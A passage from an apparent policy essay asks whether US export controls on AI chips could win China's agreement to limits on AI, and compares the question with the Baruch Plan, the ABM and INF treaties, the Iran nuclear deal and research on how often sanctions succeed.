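Enforcement tools are also nearly irrelevant to shared testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that China already requires developers to register and test models, and that future advances in safety testing may come from either country. If the two governments also promised to hold back models that failed, each would need proof that the other had tested the right model. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has tried using hardware security features to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the software group OpenMined. Suspicion of American chips could make such tests harder to run on Nvidia hardware in China, so the controls may slightly hinder shared testing.

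The controls also do little to help verify limits on how AI is used. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Many military uses need only small models, so they don't create unusual chip demand that would reveal them.

Export control enforcement would help somewhat with the initial count of chips under a pacing agreement, because Washington would start with sales records, experienced inspectors and some knowledge of smuggling networks. These will become less useful as China makes more of its own chips, and the reputation of American tracking tools is already a hindrance. Enforcement also gives Beijing no early warning of American cheating, so China would have to trust Washington more before signing.

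Chip counts matter even less if the agreement limits research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of these methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, too few to detect reliably with any known technique. The paper lists 28 ways to check or support limits on research, and only five involve monitoring what declared chips do. Most of the others concern people, code and documents.

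The controls would help most with a treaty that halts development, though they would take a different form. Scher and Thiergart's methods include shared export controls, under which members agree on which countries may receive chips and an international authority issues the licences. China would help run that system instead of being its target. Existing controls make such a treaty somewhat easier because they keep advanced chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to join.

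A halt would also leave the least room for error over hidden chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. Unless the treaty also stopped research on algorithms, after two years 5,000 hidden chips could do what took 45,000 at the start.

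## What arms control and sanctions show about bargaining from strength

No government has yet traded compute for limits on AI, so the best evidence on whether a lead can secure an agreement comes from older bargains over weapons and oil. Four useful cases are the Baruch Plan for atomic weapons, the treaty limiting missile defences, the treaty banning medium-range missiles and the Iran nuclear deal. In each case it matters whether the United States would really have given up its advantage, whether the other government wanted it to, how the parties checked compliance, and whether they kept the bargain.

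### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Its negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working, according to his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The plan would also have barred the great powers from using their United Nations vetoes to protect violators.

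Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the veto would stay. In December, 10 of the 12 members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council, the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

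Washington was willing to trade its atomic monopoly only at the end of the process. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan began with a survey of Soviet raw materials, so the United States could have obtained that information and then stopped before giving up anything. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected at the time that Moscow's only bargaining chips were its secret research and its secret uranium reserves, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Many American officials also thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe with a smaller army, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

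Stalin meant to end the American nuclear monopoly by building his own bomb. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945, the historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Cables from Stalin's papers show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. Holloway doesn't take this as evidence that Stalin wanted an agreement, and Gromyko said 40 years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

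The Carnegie Endowment partly blames the plan's terms, since Stalin would not accept a plan that might lock in the American advantage even briefly. Zaidi and Dafoe think better terms would not have been enough. The two countries were also quarrelling over Europe and Iran, the West had discovered Soviet atomic spies, and Stalin opposed foreign inspectors. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that very different circumstances might have produced an agreement, including parity in both nuclear and conventional forces, because equals could more easily have found a symmetrical bargain. That is speculation about a single case. The United States failed to get an agreement even with a nuclear monopoly, but this doesn't show that the monopoly was what prevented one.

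American officials also overestimated how long their advantage would last, partly because they trusted a chokepoint: the world's high-grade uranium, which the United States was secretly trying to control. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union had only low-grade ore and would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use it quickly. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had been much closer, giving the lead no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Officials who expected a long monopoly had little reason to trade it away while it was most valuable.

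### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming warheads. In 1969 President Nixon proposed one called Safeguard, with up to 12 sites. The Soviet Union already had a smaller system around Moscow. The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two sites, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one.

Nixon did not want to trade Safeguard away. He supported missile defence and was reluctant to limit the system, according to the Wilson Center's history of the talks. But Congress left him little choice. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly on whether to stop the deployment, and only the vice president's vote saved it. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr 2001) includes declassified records that show how weak the system's supporters thought it was. In January 1971, two aides to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, reported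 that four sites would save only about ten more American missiles than no defence would against the worst threat they expected. That August, Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He kept asking for them because the administration had already requested the money and because they put pressure on Moscow.

*Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) says that full Safeguard could not get through Congress "under any circumstances". The United States was therefore trading away a system it probably couldn't have built.

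Moscow wanted limits on missile defence, and it may have wanted them even if the United States had not been building Safeguard. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed restricting each country to a defence of its capital. Kissinger apparently expected a refusal, but the Soviet delegation showed interest and held to the idea for over a year while Washington tried to back out of it. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet leaders had concluded that a race in missile defence was not in their interest. Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, adds that they probably knew support for Safeguard in Congress was thin and may have had their own doubts about the cost and the technology.

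Safeguard may also have helped the United States obtain a freeze on the number of long-range missiles. *Nixon and Arms Control* describes how Nixon and Kissinger insisted on linking limits on defences to limits on offensive missiles. In May 1971 the chief Soviet negotiator raised the possibility of settling missile defence first, but Kissinger held out for negotiating both together. Moscow agreed, and the talks led to the freeze as well as the ABM Treaty. The freeze is better evidence of leverage than the treaty, because Moscow had shown less interest in a freeze.

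Each country used its own satellites to check the other's compliance, both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and a joint commission handled disputes. These measures were enough because the radars for a national missile defence are enormous and take years to build. The Soviet Union built one radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty prohibited it, and admitted the violation in 1989. The treaty otherwise held until the United States withdrew in 2002.

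### NATO's missiles and the 1987 treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO responded in December 1979 by deciding to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 and, in the meantime, to offer talks on limiting such weapons on both sides. German History in Documents and Images reproduces the communiqué in *NATO’s Dual-Track Decision* (1979).

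NATO intended the missiles only partly as a bargaining chip. It said it had to modernise its forces even if Moscow limited the SS-20, because some allies doubted that Washington would defend them once Soviet missiles could hit American cities. But in November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the whole deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped the SS-20 and two older missiles. Soviet leaders knew when the missiles would be deployed and what would prevent it. Washington's November 2026 rule on remote access carried no such condition.

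The Soviet Union cared a great deal about the American missiles, some of which might have struck command posts with almost no warning. But it first responded to their deployment in late 1983 by walking out of both these talks and the separate talks on long-range weapons. Soviet negotiators came back in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power. By June 1987 Gorbachev had gone from offering to remove the missiles from Europe to accepting a worldwide ban. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed that December, eliminated all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States destroyed 846 missiles, and the Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many.

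Woolf thinks Gorbachev's leadership explains the treaty at least as well as the missiles do. Gorbachev wanted to transform the Soviet economy and reduce the burden of the arms race, while his predecessors had responded to the same deployment by quitting the talks. In *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, Cooper (2025) concedes that causes are hard to establish but believes that arming while offering talks played an important part in several Cold War treaties, including this one.

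These views are compatible. NATO governments thought Moscow was unlikely to bargain away the SS-20 unless it faced a similar threat, and they were probably right. The deployment gave Washington something to trade, but for more than a year no Soviet leader wanted the deal. Eight years passed between NATO's decision and the treaty. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years can't count on a new government in Beijing taking power before then.

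The INF Treaty allowed much more intrusive checks than the ABM Treaty. Inspectors visited bases and storage sites, and each country could station inspectors permanently outside one missile factory in the other. Because the treaty banned a whole class of weapon, a single missile of that class was enough to prove a violation. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

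The talks on long-range weapons offer less support for building up first. American defence spending rose by 34% between 1981 and 1986, but Woolf notes that the talks made no progress while budgets were rising. They took nine years, and the last part went slowly because negotiators had to agree how to count new American weapons. The Reagan administration had also persuaded Congress to fund the MX missile partly by calling it a bargaining chip. There is no evidence that the administration planned to cancel the missile, and the resulting treaty did not restrain it. Officials can use the promise of a future trade to win votes for something they intend to keep, and supporters of chip controls who want to deny China the chips have the same temptation.

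### Sanctions on Iran and the 2015 deal

The Iran case is the closest to the chip controls because Washington was withholding trade. In 2012 the European Union banned imports of Iranian oil, and the United States threatened foreign banks and buyers with penalties. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than a million in 2013. Iran signed an interim agreement in November 2013 and a full one in July 2015, in which it agreed to cut its stock of enriched uranium by about 98%, remove about two-thirds of its enrichment centrifuges and enrich uranium only to a level far below weapons grade. In January 2016 the other parties lifted most of the sanctions they had imposed over the nuclear programme.

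The United States was willing to trade these sanctions away, and Iran badly wanted them gone. But Washington kept other sanctions over missiles, terrorism and human rights, and many foreign banks avoided Iran for fear of violating them. Iranian leaders complained that they were getting less than they had been promised.

CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, counts the financial sanctions on Iran as a success, but there are at least two other explanations for the nuclear deal. Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani in June 2013 after he had campaigned for better relations with the West. Washington had also long demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, but in secret talks in Oman it signalled that it could accept a small programme under inspection. While sanctions hurt Iran's economy, its nuclear programme grew from fewer than 200 centrifuges in 2003 to about 19,000 in 2013, so Iran had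 much more to bargain with by the time the two governments negotiated seriously.

International inspectors monitored Iran's declared nuclear sites and could demand access to others. The United States had promised only to lift sanctions, and Iran could verify that without inspectors. If an AI agreement required American laboratories to slow down, Beijing would find that harder to check.

The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump withdrew anyway in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

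The order of the steps had favoured Washington. Iran shipped out its uranium and disabled the core of a reactor before it got sanctions relief, and a US president could cancel that relief by signing an order. The deal also let any party that accused Iran of a serious violation bring back UN sanctions without facing a veto, a power Baruch had wanted in 1946. The United States faced no comparable penalty, although Iran could stop complying in response. China was a party to the deal, and American officials later punished Chinese companies for buying Iranian oil. Beijing therefore has direct experience of the kind of reversal it would fear in a deal over chips.

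### Equal limits and one-sided ones

| Bargain | American position beforehand | Length of talks | Who had to accept limits | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baruch Plan | Only country with the bomb | 6 months | The Soviet Union first, the United States later | No agreement |
| ABM Treaty | Behind in working defences, ahead in plans | 2.5 years | Both equally | Lasted almost 30 years |
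| INF Treaty | Behind until 1983 | 6 years, including a break of over a year | Both equally | Lasted 31 years |
| Iran deal | Far stronger economy | 20 months after the interim agreement | Iran | United States left within 3 years |

Both of the long-lasting bargains put the same limit on each country. Each had a reason to comply, because breaking the treaty would have freed the other to build the same weapons. The Iran deal put no such limit on the United States, which expected to gain by leaving and restoring sanctions. Four cases can't establish a rule, but these favour Ales Ziegler's equal ceiling over an agreement that restrains only China in return for chips.

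The table is also evidence against a simple version of bargaining from strength. In both successful arms treaties, the United States was catching up with something the Soviet Union had already deployed. Cooper wants Washington to build more nuclear weapons to gain leverage, but only enough to narrow the gaps with Russia and China. He writes that pursuing superiority would "all but rule out" cooperative arms control. Chip controls are meant to widen a gap that already favours the United States, so the two treaties are weak precedents for them. Cooper also expects governments to be stubborn when they think their weakness is temporary, and he sees China's nuclear weakness that way. If Beijing thinks its chip shortage is temporary too, it has reason to wait.

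Defenders of the controls can cite Iran, where the stronger party did get an agreement. They can also cite START II, a 1993 treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, which Russia signed when it was short of money and politically weak. Woolf calls it an unambiguous case of negotiating from strength. START II never took effect, though, and Russia abandoned it in 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty. In both cases Washington used its strength to get good terms, but the terms didn't last.

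A simpler explanation for how long the bargains lasted is bipartisan support in Washington. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5. President Obama never submitted the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty, and most Republicans opposed it. Senate approval doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last, since presidents withdrew from both treaties without asking the Senate again. But both treaties lasted through several changes of party in the White House, while the United States left the Iran deal after the first such change.

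### How often sanctions work

The best-known study of sanctions found that they worked in about a third of cases. Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, assisted by Kimberly Ann Elliott, counted 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. For sanctions imposed after 1973, the success rate was 24%.

The study gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the government imposing sanctions got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A case therefore counted as a success if the target gave way only in part (3) and the sanctions made a substantial but not decisive contribution (3). According to a defense of the study in Cato Unbound, pleasing voters at home did not count as success. For example, Reagan's mild sanctions after the Soviet Union shot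 down a Korean airliner in 1983 satisfied public anger, but few officials expected them to change Soviet policy.

The political scientist Robert Pape went through the 40 successes again in 1997 and accepted only five, which is about 4% of all the cases. He required the target to concede a significant part of what the other government demanded, after the threat or use of sanctions, with no more credible explanation for the concession. His objections to the other 35 were:

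| Pape's verdict | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Force, not sanctions, decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target never made the concession | 8 |
| A trade dispute, not an attempt to change policy | 6 |
| Too unclear to judge | 3 |

Much of the gap comes from the two definitions. A government that uses sanctions alongside military pressure may care only that the combination worked. Pape's test is better suited to judging whether chip controls supply leverage, because it rules out cases in which the target would have given way for some other reason. But it may be too strict. The Iran deal could fail it because of Rouhani's election, even if sanctions helped him win.

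The success rate of sanctions varies widely with their aim. In the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) extended the study to 174 case histories, splitting some by aim, and again found an overall success rate of 34%. The rate was 51% for modest changes of policy, 30% for most major changes and 31% for attempts to weaken a rival's armed forces. For China, an incident hotline would be a modest change and a pacing agreement a major one.

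According to CNAS, researchers generally agree that conventional trade and financial sanctions succeed about 40% of the time, and most targeted sanctions, including those aimed at a single sector, about 20% of the time. Chip controls are designed to be targeted, but advanced chips are far harder for a country to do without than most goods restricted by targeted sanctions.

These rates probably understate what threats can do. A government that gives in to a threat avoids the sanctions, so counting only imposed sanctions leaves out many of the easiest successes. This strengthens the case for threatening new restrictions more than the case for existing ones, which China has endured for four years without agreeing to limit its models.

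These figures can't be used as forecasts for China, because most of the targets had small economies and could do little to retaliate, while China can cut off rare earth exports. A one-third success rate is likely too high an estimate for a pacing agreement, even on Hufbauer's generous definition of success.

### How chips differ from missiles and oil

The SS-20 missile had no civilian use, so governments could ban its whole class without harming their economies, and the ban made cheating easy to recognise. Baruch had wanted violations of atomic energy controls to be similarly easy to spot. He said that if only the international authority could do dangerous work, anyone else seen doing it would be an "unambiguous danger signal". A data centre full of AI chips is not such a signal, because most of these data centres serve ordinary customers.

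The civilian market for chips also makes it politically harder to keep export controls in place until China makes a concession. Reagan could hold out for the terms he wanted on Pershing missiles without pressure from exporters, because no company expected to sell the missiles to Moscow. Nvidia loses billions of dollars while Washington waits for a concession on AI. Its lobbying makes a promise of chip sales more believable, since someone in Washington will defend the sales, but it also makes Washington more likely to allow them without getting a concession in return.

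Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, extra ones make little difference, so it can trade some away without becoming less safe. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful. A government that gives up part of its lead in compute may therefore lose capability it would have used.

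Chips also lose value during negotiations. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, a chip offered at the start of talks would be worth about 42% as much as a new one after two and a half years, the length of the ABM Treaty negotiations. After six years, as with the INF Treaty, it would be worth an eighth as much. A promise to sell a specific chip, such as the H200, could therefore lose most of its value before the two governments signed. Washington would do better to promise chips no more than a certain number of months behind the best.

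Lifting chip controls would make up for less of China's past losses than lifting oil sanctions did for Iran's. Iran could sell in 2016 the oil that sanctions had kept in the ground in 2013, but China can't go back and do the training runs it missed. Chip relief would also be harder to reverse. Iran's oil customers began to leave within months of the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal, whereas chips already delivered would stay in China.

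The largest difference between chip controls and NATO's missiles may be that the controls create customers for a substitute, as they have for Huawei, while the missiles did nothing to help the Soviet Union build more SS-20s. The nearest precedent is the uranium that Groves thought the Soviet Union could not extract, yet Moscow had a bomb four years after Hiroshima. Advanced chipmaking has proved the stronger chokepoint so far, since Huawei still depended on foreign memory four years after the October 2022 controls. Like the officials of 1946, an American government that wants to use this chokepoint as leverage has to guess how long it will hold.
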